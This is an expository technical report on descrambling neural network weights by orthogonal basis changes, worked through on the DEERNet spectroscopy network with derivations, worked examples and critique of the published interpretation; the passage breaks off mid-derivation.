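# Choosing a readable basis for neural network weights, and whether the method changes the explanation

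## What does it mean to choose a basis for a network's weights?

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another through a chain of simple steps. In the plainest kind, the fully connected feed-forward network, each step has two parts. The network multiplies the incoming list x by a table of numbers, the weight matrix W, so that every number coming out is a weighted sum of all the numbers going in. It then applies a fixed nonlinear function φ to each sum separately, for instance the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), which squeezes any number into the range between −1 and 1. The two parts together make a layer. Each outgoing number belongs to one neuron of the layer, and the sums before the nonlinear function are the layer's preactivations. A network with two layers therefore computes

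y = φ₂(W₂ φ₁(W₁x)).

The neurons between W₁ and W₂ are called hidden because they are neither inputs nor outputs. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them until the network's outputs match a large set of examples. We can then read every number in W₁, but the numbers may look random even when the layer does something simple. One remedy is to rewrite the same weights in a different basis, meaning a different set of coordinates.

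Weight matrices are hard to read partly because the rows of W₁ are in no meaningful order. If the input is a signal sampled at successive moments, neighbouring columns of W₁ correspond to neighbouring moments, so a pattern running across them means something. The same holds for the rows of W₂ if the output is also an ordered quantity. The hidden neurons have no such order, because training starts from random weights and doesn't reward placing similar neurons side by side. Amey, Keeley and colleagues (2021) call such matrices "scrambled" in *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*.

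Exchanging rows 3 and 7 of W₁ and columns 3 and 7 of W₂ swaps two hidden neurons but leaves the output the same for every input. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) explains that if Π is a permutation matrix, which only reorders a list, then φ(Πz) = Πφ(z), because the activation function φ acts on each entry in the same way. Eighty hidden neurons have about 7 × 10¹¹⁸ possible orders, all of which give the same output. Even the right order may not make the weights readable. If a layer spreads one operation over many neurons, a reader has to combine neurons to see it.

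### Inserting P⁻¹P

A basis change does the combining. Take any invertible matrix P, meaning one whose effect a second matrix P⁻¹ undoes. The product P⁻¹P does nothing, so it can stand anywhere in the chain:

W₂ φ(W₁x) = W₂ φ(P⁻¹ · PW₁x).

The output is the same for every input, but the expression now contains PW₁, which a person can read in place of W₁. Each row of PW₁ is a weighted sum of the rows of W₁. For example, if a layer has two inputs and its two neurons compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, its weight matrix W has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). If P has rows (½, ½) and (½, −½), then PW has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so in the new coordinates the layer outputs x₁ and x₂.

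In the example, P is the inverse of W. Choosing P this way turns any square invertible weight matrix into the identity matrix, which is easy to read but contains no information about the layer, because that information has all moved into P⁻¹. We therefore need one rule to limit the choice of P and another to choose among the options that remain.

Amey and colleagues derive their limits on P from what a reader needs. P should be linear, so that the sum of two signals becomes the sum of their rewritten forms, and invertible, so that no information is lost. The set of permitted choices for P should contain all permutations and preferably be continuous, because searching discrete options is hard. They settle on rotations, the orthogonal matrices that exclude reflections, partly because physical signals often have equivalent forms related by an orthogonal transformation, such as the cosine transform.

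An orthogonal matrix only rotates or reflects, and its transpose (the matrix with rows and columns exchanged) is its inverse. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) sends the point (5, 0) to (3, 4), which changes its direction but keeps its length at 5. Because an orthogonal matrix never stretches anything, it cannot turn an arbitrary W into the identity.

The remaining freedom is still large, since rotations of 80 hidden neurons have 80 × 79 / 2 = 3,160 independent parameters. To choose a rotation, the method needs a criterion, a number that stands in for readability. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2024) state the general problem in *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*. In their formulation, a matrix S holds the layer's preactivations for the whole dataset, with one row per neuron and one column per input. The descrambler is the permitted P that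 gives PS the best value of the criterion, and PW is the matrix of descrambled weights. The method therefore chooses P by its effect on the signals, although a person then looks at the weights. For signals that vary in time, Amey and colleagues chose smoothness as the criterion.

Amey and colleagues also allow inserting P⁻¹P after the nonlinearity, as W₂P⁻¹ · Pφ(W₁x). P then mixes the neurons' outputs instead of their preactivations, and P⁻¹ merges with the next weight matrix, W₂.

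### Where the freedom stops

If P is applied before the nonlinear function φ, P⁻¹ cannot be merged with anything, because it must also act before φ and a general rotation does not commute with φ as a permutation does. For example, tanh maps the preactivations (2, 0) to (0.964, 0), but rotating them by 45 degrees, applying tanh and rotating back gives (1.256, 0). A matrix applied after the tanh would have to scale this vector by 0.77 to correct it. Starting from (1, 0), the same procedure gives (0.861, 0) instead of (0.762, 0), which requires a factor of 0.88. No matrix can correct both results, because they lie on the same line through the origin and a matrix scales every vector on that line by the same factor.

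Which matrices pass through a nonlinear function depends entirely on the function. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) works out the matrices for each common function, and *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the same topic.

| Function between the two weight matrices | Basis changes that the next weight matrix can absorb |
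|---|---|
| None (a linear network) | Any invertible matrix |
| Tanh | Permutations and sign flips |
| ReLU (negative numbers become zero) | Permutations combined with positive rescaling |
| Logistic sigmoid | Permutations |
| Radial rescaling (depends only on the vector's length) | Any orthogonal matrix |

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the limit on a small image classifier with ReLU. They multiplied one layer's weights by a random matrix, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers for 50 passes through the data. When the matrix was a permutation with positive rescaling, the later layers could largely compensate. Accuracy was clearly lower when the matrix was a random rotation.

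For a tanh network, PW₁ with a general rotation P is a way of reading the first layer. The network's computation stays the same only because P⁻¹ undoes the rotation before tanh acts, so PW₁ is not itself the first layer of an equivalent tanh network.

One objection to rotating at all is that the neurons may be the natural coordinates, since the nonlinear function acts on them one by one. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) partly supports this. In one test, a small network for handwritten digits applied tanh along directions other than the neurons. After training, the network's internal vectors clustered around those directions instead of the neurons, so the neuron basis is special because the nonlinear function acts along it. Godfrey and colleagues report a similar result for image networks, where randomly rotating the basis made units harder to interpret if a ReLU was present but not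 if it was absent.

Neither result rules out a well-chosen rotation, since both compare neurons with directions that nobody selected for readability. But they do show that a description of PW₁ is incomplete, because it covers the linear half of the layer and leaves out what tanh then does to the individual neurons. This omission matters little when the preactivations are small, because tanh is nearly linear there (tanh 0.1 is 0.0997), and it matters more as they approach the flat ends of the curve.

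Even in a fixed basis, networks with different hidden layers can compute the same function. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with more hidden neurons than their task requires. Such a network can duplicate a neuron, or carry extra neurons whose effects on the output cancel, without changing the function it computes. The paper shows pairs of these networks in which the similarities between one network's hidden responses to different inputs are nearly uncorrelated with those in the other. An orthogonal basis change cannot produce this difference, because it preserves every length and angle. An explanation of a network's weights therefore describes one implementation of a function, and another network that computes the same function may need a different explanation.

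### Eigendecomposition, SVD, principal components and gradient descent

There are two routes to a descrambler, calculation and search, and between them they use four standard tools.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and the eigenvalue is the stretching factor. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) stretches the direction (1, 1) by 3 and the direction (1, −1) by 1. An eigendecomposition lists all such directions with their factors. For a symmetric matrix like this one, the directions are at right angles, so they form the columns of an orthogonal matrix.

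The singular value decomposition, or SVD, does a similar job for matrices that send one kind of list to another. It writes W as UΣVᵀ. The columns of V are input directions, Σ holds a gain for each one, and the columns of U are the corresponding output directions. If W has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0), it sends the input (0, 1) to (2, 0), with gain 2, and the input (1, 0) to (0, 1), with gain 1. Worswick, Spencer and colleagues (2018), in *Deep neural network processing of DEER data*, describe the parts as a library of input signals, a set of amplification coefficients and a library of output signals.

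An orthogonal basis change P turns the SVD W = UΣVᵀ into PW = (PU)ΣVᵀ. The input directions and the gains stay the same. Only the coordinates of the output directions change, because they are written in terms of the scrambled neurons.

Principal component analysis applies the eigendecomposition to data. Suppose three inputs give two neurons the preactivations (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). These are the columns of S. Multiplying S by its transpose gives SSᵀ, which is the autocorrelation matrix up to scaling and records how strongly the neurons vary together. Here SSᵀ is again the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). Its first eigenvector, (1, 1), is the first principal component. Both neurons rise together in this direction, which accounts for 3 of the 4 units of squared signal, and the direction (1, −1) accounts for the other unit. Sule and colleagues do not subtract the average from the data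 first, as statisticians usually do. The SVD of S gives the same directions, because its output directions are the eigenvectors of SSᵀ, and its gains are the square roots of the eigenvalues.

Gradient descent is a search, unlike the other three, which are calculations. It computes the slope of a quantity at the current point, takes a small step downhill, and repeats. For example, to minimise (x² − 1)² from x = 0.5, it computes the slope there, −1.5, and moves x by a tenth of that amount in the downhill direction, to 0.65. The next step leads to 0.80, and the sequence settles at 1. Starting from −0.5 leads to −1 instead. Both points are minimisers with equally low values, and the starting point determines which one the search finds. Network training also uses gradient descent, so the rest of this report distinguishes two starting points. The training start is the random weights from which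 the network was trained, and the search start is the matrix P from which the later search for a readable basis begins.

### DEERNet

Researchers have read the weights of one small network, DEERNet, both by search and by calculation. DEERNet processes data from double electron–electron resonance (DEER), a magnetic resonance experiment. Russell, Cura and Lovett (2022) explain in *DEER Data Analysis Software* that DEER measures distances of a few nanometres between paramagnetic centres, which are places with unpaired electrons. Biologists often attach two magnetic tags to a protein and use the distance between them to learn about its shape.

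A pair of electrons at distance r produces a signal that oscillates at a frequency proportional to 1/r³, so doubling the distance cuts the frequency to an eighth. A real sample holds many copies of the molecule with somewhat different distances. Their oscillations overlap and drift out of step, and the combined signal decays. Distant neighbours add a slowly falling baseline and the instrument adds noise. The task is to work back from this one curve to the distribution of distances, p(r). Without noise and baseline the measured signal would be

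Γ(t) = ∫ p(r) γ(r, t) dr,

where γ(r, t) is the signal of a single pair. Running the integral forwards is easy. Running it backwards is what mathematicians call an ill-posed problem, because an arbitrarily small change in the measured curve can produce a sizeable change in the distribution. The established remedy, Tikhonov regularisation, adds a penalty on the second derivative of the answer and so favours smooth distributions.

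Worswick and colleagues trained networks to do the inversion instead. Real distance distributions are seldom known exactly, so they simulated the data by drawing distributions at random, computing the corresponding signals, and adding random baselines and noise. They also found that biases, the constant offsets many networks add to each neuron, made no difference to performance, so we can safely leave them out of the algebra.

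The version that Amey and colleagues took apart is the simplest one:

p = logsig(W₂ tanh(W₁x)).

The input x holds 256 signal samples in order of time, and the output holds 256 values in order of distance. The final function, logsig, keeps every output positive, as a probability density must be. Amey and colleagues reduced the hidden layer, which is the scrambled part of the network, from 256 neurons to as few as 80 by discarding insignificant singular values. With 80 neurons, W₁ is 80 × 256 and W₂ is 256 × 80.

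That reduction may lower accuracy. When Worswick and colleagues narrowed the middle of a three-layer network from 256 neurons to 64, the mean relative error rose from 0.077 to 0.086, although the extra neurons had seemed idle based on the singular values. The error also fell with depth, from 0.090 with two layers to 0.069 with five or six. The network with the best-studied weights is thus the least accurate of its family. Its appeal is that the physics is well understood, so a specialist has a fair chance of recognising the right operation in the weights. DEERNet is also still in use. A structural biology paper, *A biased allosteric modulator functions as a molecular glue*, reports distances obtained by averaging DEERNet's answer with that of Tikhonov regularisation.

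### The matrix, the picture and the sentence

For a given layer, each method produces a descrambler P and descrambled weights PW, which a person then describes in a sentence such as "this layer filters out high-frequency noise". If two methods agree on one of these three, that does not guarantee they agree on the others.

Different descramblers P can give the same descrambled weights PW. If W has rows (1, 2) and (0, 0), the second neuron always outputs zero, so flipping its sign changes P but not PW. If a neuron or a mixture of neurons has a tiny gain, flipping its sign barely changes PW. Sule and colleagues computed the descrambler of DEERNet's first layer in four ways and got four visibly different matrices P with nearly identical products PW.

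Different descrambled weights can also support the same explanation of what a layer does. For example, replacing P with −P changes the sign of every entry of PW, but a layer that removes a slow baseline still removes it.

The last step, from PW to the sentence, has no formula. The 2019 preprint of *Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups*, by Amey, Keeley and colleagues, describes the second layer of DEERNet as a "Fourier-like" transform from time to frequency; the published version calls it a time–distance transform. The two descriptions are compatible, but they suggest different mathematics. Amey and colleagues concede that recognising the operations took an uncomfortable amount of specialist knowledge, and that the descrambled first layer might still mean nothing to an outsider.

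## How does gradient descent find a readable basis?

Amey and colleagues assume that each layer of a network has some basis in which the signals make the layer's job clear to a competent person. This may be false for a particular network, in which case their search still returns a basis, but not a readable one. For signals that vary in time, the search minimizes how rough the signals are in the chosen basis.

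### Measuring smoothness

Feed one input x into DEERNet and list the 80 rotated preactivations, v = PW₁x. We can draw this list as a curve, with the position in the list along the horizontal axis. The smoothness criterion measures how sharply the curve bends:

Λ(v) = ‖Dv‖².

Here D is a matrix that computes the second derivative, and ‖ ‖² means the sum of the squares of all entries. In its simplest form, D replaces each value with the sum of its two neighbours minus twice the value, with the first and last positions treated as neighbours. The curve (1, 0, −1, 0) has a criterion value of 8. Swapping its two middle entries gives (1, −1, 0, 0), which is more jagged and has a value of 20.

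Amey and colleagues use a Fourier version of D, which splits the curve into sine and cosine waves and scales each wave by the square of its frequency. A flat curve therefore adds nothing to the criterion, and a wave with two cycles across the layer adds 16 times as much as an equally strong wave with one cycle.

A single signal would be too easy to smooth. A rotation can turn (1, 0, −1, 0) into four equal values of about 0.71, which have the same total length and make a perfectly flat curve. But one rotation has to serve every signal that the layer produces, so Amey and colleagues add up the criterion over the whole training database. With the preactivations in the columns of S, the total is

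η = ‖DPS‖².

The criterion applies to the signals rather than the weights because a matrix can be easy to interpret without being smooth. The identity matrix passes a smooth signal through unchanged, yet each of its columns is a single spike. Minimising ‖DPW‖² would penalise those spikes, whereas ‖DPS‖² depends only on how smooth the outgoing signals are. S also reflects the training data, since input patterns that are strong and frequent there contribute most to it.

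The search chooses 80 new coordinates for the hidden layer, ordered so that typical signals change gradually from one coordinate to the next. Amey and colleagues interpret position in this order as time. This is reasonable for a network that processes time signals, but the hidden layer has no built-in time axis, and the search criterion does not involve time.

### Staying among the rotations

Without any limit on P, the best choice would be P = 0, which turns every signal into a flat line of zeros. Requiring P to be invertible doesn't solve the problem, because dividing every signal by 1,000 is invertible and divides the criterion by a million without making anything easier to read. A rotation preserves the length of every signal, so the criterion can fall only if the signals become smoother.

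Ordinary gradient descent would soon leave the rotations, because adding a small correction to each entry of a rotation matrix generally produces a matrix that also stretches. Amey and colleagues avoid this by describing P through a second matrix, Q, whose entries can change freely. Q is antisymmetric, meaning that its diagonal is zero and each entry below the diagonal is the negative of its mirror image above. The Cayley transform then converts Q into a rotation:

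P = (I − Q)(I + Q)⁻¹,

where I is the identity matrix. For two neurons, the matrix Q with rows (0, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0) gives the matrix P with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), which is the rotation that sent (5, 0) to (3, 4) in the earlier example. Setting Q = 0 gives P = I, which leaves the neurons as they are. Sule and colleagues describe this search start as "no explanation".

Q has one free entry for each pair of neurons, so a rotation in DEERNet's hidden layer has 3,160 parameters. To keep Q antisymmetric during the search, the program varies only the entries on one side of the diagonal and fills in the other side with their negatives. Keeley (2024) describes this procedure in *An Application of Artificial Intelligence to a Linear Inverse Problem*, a doctoral thesis by one of the method's inventors.

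A more familiar way to turn Q into a rotation is the matrix exponential, exp(Q) = I + Q + Q²/2 + Q³/6 + …, which can produce every rotation. Amey and colleagues rejected it because its derivatives take a lot of computation and it loses accuracy in computer arithmetic. The Cayley transform is easier to differentiate and less sensitive to extreme eigenvalues.

In exchange, the Cayley transform misses some rotations. Adding I to both sides of its formula gives

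P + I = 2(I + Q)⁻¹.

The right-hand side is always invertible, so P can never send a direction to its exact opposite, because P + I would then send that direction to zero. With two neurons and an off-diagonal entry q, the angle of rotation is 2 arctan q. This is 90 degrees for q = 1 and about 169 degrees for q = 10, but no finite q gives 180 degrees. With 80 neurons, the missing rotations include simple ones, such as flipping the signs of two neurons. The search can get arbitrarily close to the missing rotations by letting the entries of Q grow, so their absence should seldom matter in practice.

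Gradient descent also cannot reach reflections. Exchanging two neurons is a reflection, so half of all permutations lie outside the permitted set, although Amey and colleagues wanted that set to contain every permutation. This doesn't affect the lowest value the smoothness criterion can reach, because any reflection can be turned into a rotation with the same value by flipping the sign of each signal's average and leaving the rest of the signal alone. The second derivative doesn't depend on the average, so the flip leaves the criterion unchanged.

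### Following the slope

The search now needs the slope of η with respect to Q. In the supplement to their preprint, Amey and colleagues derive it with the chain rule. The slope with respect to P is 2DᵀDPSSᵀ. A small change dQ in Q changes P by −(I + Q)⁻¹ dQ (I + P). Combining the two gives

∂η/∂Q = −2 (I + Q)⁻ᵀ [DᵀD] P [SSᵀ] (I + P)ᵀ,

where the superscript −T means the transpose of the inverse. This formula treats all the entries of Q as independent. Since each free entry also fixes its mirror image, its slope is the difference between two mirrored entries of the result.

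The matrices in square brackets never change during the search, so the program can compute them once, which saves a lot of computation. With a training database of 100,000 simulated signals, S for an 80-neuron layer has eight million entries, while SSᵀ has only 6,400. The program can also build SSᵀ from small batches of signals. Amey and colleagues conclude that any computer able to train a network can also descramble it.

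Plain gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, so it can zigzag or creep when the surface curves much more in some directions than in others. Newton's method corrects for the curvature, but with 3,160 free parameters the full table of curvatures has about ten million entries. Amey and colleagues use L-BFGS (limited-memory Broyden–Fletcher–Goldfarb–Shanno), a quasi-Newton optimiser that estimates the curvature from how the slope changed over the last few steps.

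The optimiser stops when the slope is close to zero, and multiplying the final P by W then gives the descrambled weights. A lower value of the criterion may still exist elsewhere. For this criterion, one can check the result because Sule and colleagues later found a formula that gives a minimiser directly.

### Reading the first layer

DEERNet's first weight matrix, W₁, looks like noise before descrambling and shows an interlocking pattern of waves afterwards. Keeley compares the pattern to a Toeplitz matrix, in which each diagonal repeats a single number. Multiplying by such a matrix applies the same filter at every moment of a signal. But the repeated values in the descrambled W₁ follow curved paths, which suggests that the layer also rearranges frequencies.

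To test this idea, Amey and colleagues rewrote both sides of the matrix in terms of frequency. If F is the Fourier transform, which turns a signal into its spectrum, and W is the descrambled matrix, then

y = Wx becomes Fy = (FWF⁻¹)Fx.

Each entry of FWF⁻¹ measures how strongly one input frequency contributes to one output frequency. A plain filter strengthens or weakens each frequency without converting it into another, so its large entries would all lie on the diagonal.

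Amey and colleagues identify three operations in this picture. The layer acts as a low-pass filter, blocking high frequencies and removing much of the noise. It also acts as a notch filter at zero frequency, which removes the slowly falling baseline. Between these limits, the large entries lie near a cubic curve instead of the diagonal, as if the layer took the cube root of each frequency. A possible physical reason is that frequency is proportional to 1/r³, so its cube root is proportional to 1/r.

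The evidence for the cube root is a cubic curve drawn over the picture, and Amey and colleagues say only that the layer "appears" to perform this step. It is also the only one of the three operations that depends on the descrambler. The strength of the layer's response to an input wave f is the length of W₁f, and a rotation leaves that length unchanged:

‖PW₁f‖ = ‖W₁f‖.

Anyone could therefore find the low-pass filter and the notch in the raw weights by multiplying W₁ by a wave of each frequency and measuring the length of the result. P adds an order to the hidden coordinates. Without that order, the hidden layer has no frequencies for the input frequencies to map onto.

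### Reading the second layer

Only the input side of the second weight matrix, W₂, needs a new order. Amey and colleagues therefore inserted P⁻¹P after the tanh function. They chose a new P that smoothed both the rotated hidden signals, P tanh(W₁X), where X holds all the inputs, and the weights W₂P⁻¹ along the hidden dimension. Smoothing the weights departs from their principle of judging a basis by its signals, and the article does not give the relative importance of the two terms. Keeley describes a simpler version that smooths only the signals, and reports the same interpretation.

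In the descrambled W₂, fast oscillations map to short distances and slow oscillations to long ones, as the physics requires. Keeley adds that the matrix roughly resembles the pseudoinverse of the DEER integral. A pseudoinverse is the best available substitute for an inverse when no exact or stable one exists.

Amey and colleagues then took the SVD of the descrambled matrix. The input directions were slightly distorted sinusoids, and the output directions resembled distorted Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family that begins 1, x, 2x² − 1, 4x³ − 3x. The polynomial of order n satisfies Cₙ(cos θ) = cos nθ, so each one is a cosine wave drawn on a stretched axis. On this reading, the second layer measures how much of each sinusoid the hidden signal contains and adds the matching polynomial to the output in proportion. The final logsig function then turns the resulting waves into positive peaks.

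The polynomials may also explain how DEERNet handles an ill-posed problem. Their orders are lower than the highest order a 256-point grid could represent, so the sharpest wiggles can't appear in the sum that enters logsig. This limit acts like the smoothness penalty in Tikhonov regularisation. Amey and colleagues do not know why training led to Chebyshev polynomials in particular, and they attribute the distortion of the sinusoids to imperfect training.

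They also claim that the SVD is informative only after descrambling, because a scrambled matrix has scrambled singular vectors. But this is true only on the hidden side. If W₂ = UΣVᵀ, then

W₂P⁻¹ = UΣ(PV)ᵀ.

The descrambler changes the input directions from V to PV and leaves the output directions U unchanged. The curves that resemble Chebyshev polynomials must therefore already appear in the SVD of the raw matrix, where their horizontal axis is distance. The sinusoids were visible only after descrambling.

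Amey and colleagues join the two readings into one account: the first layer cleans the signal and rearranges its frequencies, and the second converts it into distances. On this basis they call the network "completely interpreted". The account skips a step, however, because the two readings use different descramblers. If P₁ is the descrambler before tanh and P₂ the one after it, then between the two descrambled matrices the network computes

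P₂ tanh(P₁⁻¹z),

where z is the descrambled output of the first layer. When the preactivations are small, tanh changes them little, and the step is close to the rotation P₂P₁⁻¹. It drops out of the account only if P₁ and P₂ are also nearly equal. For larger preactivations, the step is nonlinear and neither picture shows it.

### A replica built from standard filters

To check their interpretation, Amey and colleagues built a processing chain from textbook components and tried it on DEER data. For the first layer they used two finite impulse response filters, which compute each new sample as a weighted sum of neighbouring samples. The first filter is the notch that removes the baseline. On a scale where 1 is the highest frequency the samples can represent, it blocks frequencies below 0.001 and passes those above 0.008. The second filter passes frequencies below 0.01 and blocks those above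 0.3, with a gradual transition in between.

A single matrix T does the rest, including the rearrangement of frequencies. To find it, they took many distance distributions, stored as the columns of a matrix B, and computed the corresponding noise-free signals, stored as the columns of A. They then chose the T that minimises

‖TA − B‖² + λ‖T‖².

The first term makes T convert signals into the right distributions. The second keeps T's entries small so that T does not amplify noise. The solution is a regularised pseudoinverse, T = BAᵀ(AAᵀ + λI)⁻¹. The L-curve method sets λ, which balances the two terms, at the bend in a plot of the fit's error against the size of the solution.

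The published example is a simulated signal whose correct distance distribution is known. The filters remove the signal's noise and baseline, and T then produces a distribution in reasonable agreement with the correct one. Amey and colleagues judge the performance similar to that of the trained networks, but the network result they refer to is for a different signal, measured on a plant protein. They also inspected a large database of other inputs but published no table of errors for it, so a reader can't tell how often or how closely the replica matches DEERNet.

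Amey and colleagues chose the replica's filter bands by hand to resemble the picture of the first layer, and for some inputs they had to adjust the bands again to match DEERNet's performance. They say these adjustments always had a physical explanation, but DEERNet uses one fixed set of weights for all inputs.

A more basic limitation is that T comes from the physics of DEER, not from the network's weights. Removing the noise and baseline and then applying a regularised inverse is a sensible way to process DEER data whether or not any network does it. The chain's success shows that these operations can solve the problem, so they are plausible candidates for what DEERNet does. It provides little evidence for the cube root, because T would include whatever rearrangement of frequencies the problem requires.

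Sule and colleagues describe the replica as an ablation study, in which researchers replace part of a system and observe the effect. But in the published result, they replaced both layers together. A more direct test would replace W₁ with the filters, keep the trained W₂, and compare the errors over thousands of simulated signals. Researchers would first have to convert the filtered signal back to the coordinates of the original neurons, so this test would also show whether the missing step between the layers matters.

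### Later uses and outside tests

Because the reading took so much specialist knowledge, Amey and colleagues recommend first establishing each layer's role with other methods, and only then descrambling the weights to see how the layer performs it. Keeley calls the interpretations "subjective" and dependent on prior knowledge of the problem, and presents the replica as the safeguard against this.

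The group has still relied on the reading in later work. *Neural networks in pulsed dipolar spectroscopy* (Keeley, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) describes a second generation of DEERNet and concludes from the earlier analysis: "It is not fully transparent, but it is translucent." The group used the filter reading to justify a loose choice of simulated baselines for the training data. They argued that if the first layer simply removes the baseline, the training data need to include only the general kind of baseline, not an exact model of it. They also credited the filter with making the network robust to certain artefacts caused by interfering microwave pulses.

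The reading also influenced the design of new networks. Keeley and colleagues wanted a version of DEERNet that could handle signals with most samples missing. Since the original appeared to use known mathematics, they guessed that the new network would need to interpolate, so they gave it the products of times and signal values that appear in interpolation formulas. In the example they show, the network performed almost as well as one with complete data. This result supports using the guess to design networks, but it doesn't show that the network interpolates.

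These arguments apply the interpretation to a rather different network. The new DEERNet has six blocks of layers instead of two layers, takes 512 samples instead of 256, and replaces tanh with a smooth function called softplus. It also rescales the signals inside each block. The evidence Keeley and colleagues cite for the filter is the 2021 analysis of the older design. Keeley's thesis extends descrambling to networks with three to five layers, but these still use tanh.

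Few researchers outside the group seem to have adopted the method. As of October 2026, a search of preprints and the web readily turns up only one independent test, in which Sule and colleagues reran the smoothness search on DEERNet and compared it with a direct calculation. There may be others in specialist journals. Amey and colleagues also used a different criterion to descramble a network that removes noise from speech, but no outside group appears to have repeated that analysis.

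## How can an eigendecomposition give the same basis directly?

The smoothness search adjusts 3,160 numbers step by step, but a formula gives a solution without any search. Sule, Spencer and Czaja (2023), in *Emergence of the SVD as an Interpretable Factorization in Deep Learning*, derived it while studying how descrambling behaves on large datasets. Their 2024 revision of the paper, *On the limits of neural network explainability via descrambling*, gives the result for any fixed dataset:

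P = TUᵀ.

The columns of U are the principal components of the layer's preactivations, from strongest to weakest. The columns of T are waves along the hidden layer, from smoothest to roughest. Multiplying a signal by Uᵀ gives the amount of each principal component in it, and multiplying the result by T replaces each component with a wave. The strongest component becomes the smoothest wave, the next strongest the next smoothest, and so on.

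### Rewriting the criterion

The derivation uses the trace, Tr, which is the sum of a square matrix's diagonal entries. For any matrix A, the sum of the squares of all entries equals Tr(AᵀA). The order of two factors inside a trace also doesn't matter, so Tr(AB) = Tr(BA). The smoothness criterion therefore becomes

‖DPS‖² = Tr(SᵀPᵀDᵀDPS) = Tr(PᵀDᵀDPSSᵀ).

Here DᵀD defines roughness, SSᵀ contains the data, and P is the only unknown. Mathematicians call this expression the Brockett cost function. Liang, Wang and colleagues note in *On Generalizing Trace Minimization* (2021) that it often serves as a practice problem for numerical optimisation, although its minimum can be found exactly using eigenvectors.

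Both DᵀD and SSᵀ are symmetric, so each has an eigendecomposition with perpendicular eigenvectors:

DᵀD = TΩTᵀ and SSᵀ = UΘ²Uᵀ.

Ω is diagonal, and its entries ω₁ ≤ ω₂ ≤ … are the roughness of each wave, which is the criterion value of that wave when scaled to length 1. The D that Amey and colleagues use treats the hidden layer as a closed loop, so we know its eigenvectors before training. They are a constant, then a sine and a cosine with one cycle across the layer, then a sine and a cosine with two cycles, and so on. Their roughness is proportional to 0, 1, 1, 16, 16, 81, 81 and so on.

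Θ² is also diagonal. Its entries θ₁² ≥ θ₂² ≥ … are the strengths of the principal components, meaning the amount of squared signal each carries over the dataset.

### Why sorting gives the minimum

Every orthogonal P corresponds to an orthogonal matrix R = TᵀPU. The entry Rᵢⱼ is the amount of wave i that principal component j contains after the rotation. Substituting P = TRUᵀ into the trace gives

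η = Σᵢ Σⱼ ωᵢ θⱼ² Rᵢⱼ².

Rᵢⱼ² is the share of component j's signal that P puts on wave i. P preserves length, so each component's shares sum to 1 over the waves. The rows of an orthogonal matrix also have length 1, so each wave's shares sum to 1 over the components. Component j has θⱼ² units of signal, which P divides among the waves in these shares, and each unit on wave i adds a penalty of ωᵢ.

Splitting a component among several waves never lowers the best achievable cost. By Birkhoff's theorem, any square table of non-negative shares whose rows and columns each add up to 1 is a weighted average of permutations, which assign each component wholly to one wave. The cost of the table is the same weighted average of the costs of those assignments. An average can't be lower than its lowest member, so at least one of them has a cost no higher than that of the split.

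It remains to find the cheapest assignment. Suppose a wave with roughness ω carries a component of strength θ², while a rougher wave, ω′, carries a stronger component, θ′². Exchanging the two components lowers the cost by

(ω′ − ω)(θ′² − θ²),

which is positive. We can repeat such exchanges until the strongest component is on the smoothest wave and the rest follow in order. This is the rearrangement inequality: if we pair two lists of numbers and add up the products, the sum is smallest when one list rises as the other falls. The sorted assignment corresponds to R = I, so P = TUᵀ, and the lowest value of the criterion is

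η = θ₁²ω₁ + θ₂²ω₂ + … + θₙ²ωₙ.

The 2024 paper has ωᵢ² instead of ωᵢ in this sum, apparently by mistake. Liang and colleagues prove a more general theorem in which each eigenvalue appears to the first power, and a small example confirms the exponent.

### An example with two neurons

The weight matrix W from the earlier SVD example has rows (0, 2) and (1, 0). For the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), the preactivations are (2, 0) and (0, 1), so SSᵀ has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1). The stronger principal component is therefore the first neuron, and the weaker is the second.

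With two positions, the second derivative depends only on the difference between the two values, so we can drop a constant factor and use (v₁ − v₂)² as the criterion for one signal. DᵀD is then the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

Rotating by an angle α turns the two signals into (2 cos α, 2 sin α) and (−sin α, cos α). The sum of their squared differences is

η = 4(1 − sin 2α) + (1 + sin 2α) = 5 − 3 sin 2α.

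The value is 5 without a rotation. The lowest value is 2, at 45 degrees. At that angle, the strong signal is (1.41, 1.41), which is flat, and the weak signal is (−0.71, 0.71), which contains all the remaining roughness. The highest value is 8, at 135 degrees, where the weak signal is flat and the strong one is rough.

The formula gives the best rotation without a search over angles. The eigenvectors of DᵀD are (1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 0, and (−1, 1)/√2, with eigenvalue 2. Since the principal components are the neurons, U = I and P = T, which is the rotation by 45 degrees. The minimum is 4 × 0 + 1 × 2 = 2, as before. Squaring the eigenvalues of DᵀD would incorrectly give 4 × 0 + 1 × 4 = 4.

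### Other minimisers, and no false ones

TUᵀ is never the only minimiser. Flipping the sign of any column of T leaves the criterion unchanged. A sine and a cosine with the same number of cycles are equally rough, so rotating the pair also leaves the criterion unchanged. This rotation shifts the waves along the layer. A layer with 80 neurons has 39 such pairs, and each can be shifted independently.

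Liang and colleagues also prove that if the strengths θᵢ² are distinct and non-zero, every minimiser turns each principal component into an eigenvector of DᵀD with the roughness that the sorted order assigns to it. Components with zero strength can become any of the remaining eigenvectors, because they add nothing to the cost.

The slope of the criterion is also zero at many matrices that aren't minimisers. *Steepest descent algorithm on orthogonal Stiefel manifolds* (2017) shows that, for distinct positive strengths, the slope is zero exactly when every component is an eigenvector, in any order. A gradient search that stops when the slope is close to zero could therefore stop near a matrix with the eigenvectors in the wrong order.

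But a wrongly ordered assignment is never a local minimum. If a stronger component is on a rougher wave than a weaker one, rotating the two towards each other by a small angle φ lowers the criterion by

(ω′ − ω)(θ′² − θ²) sin²φ,

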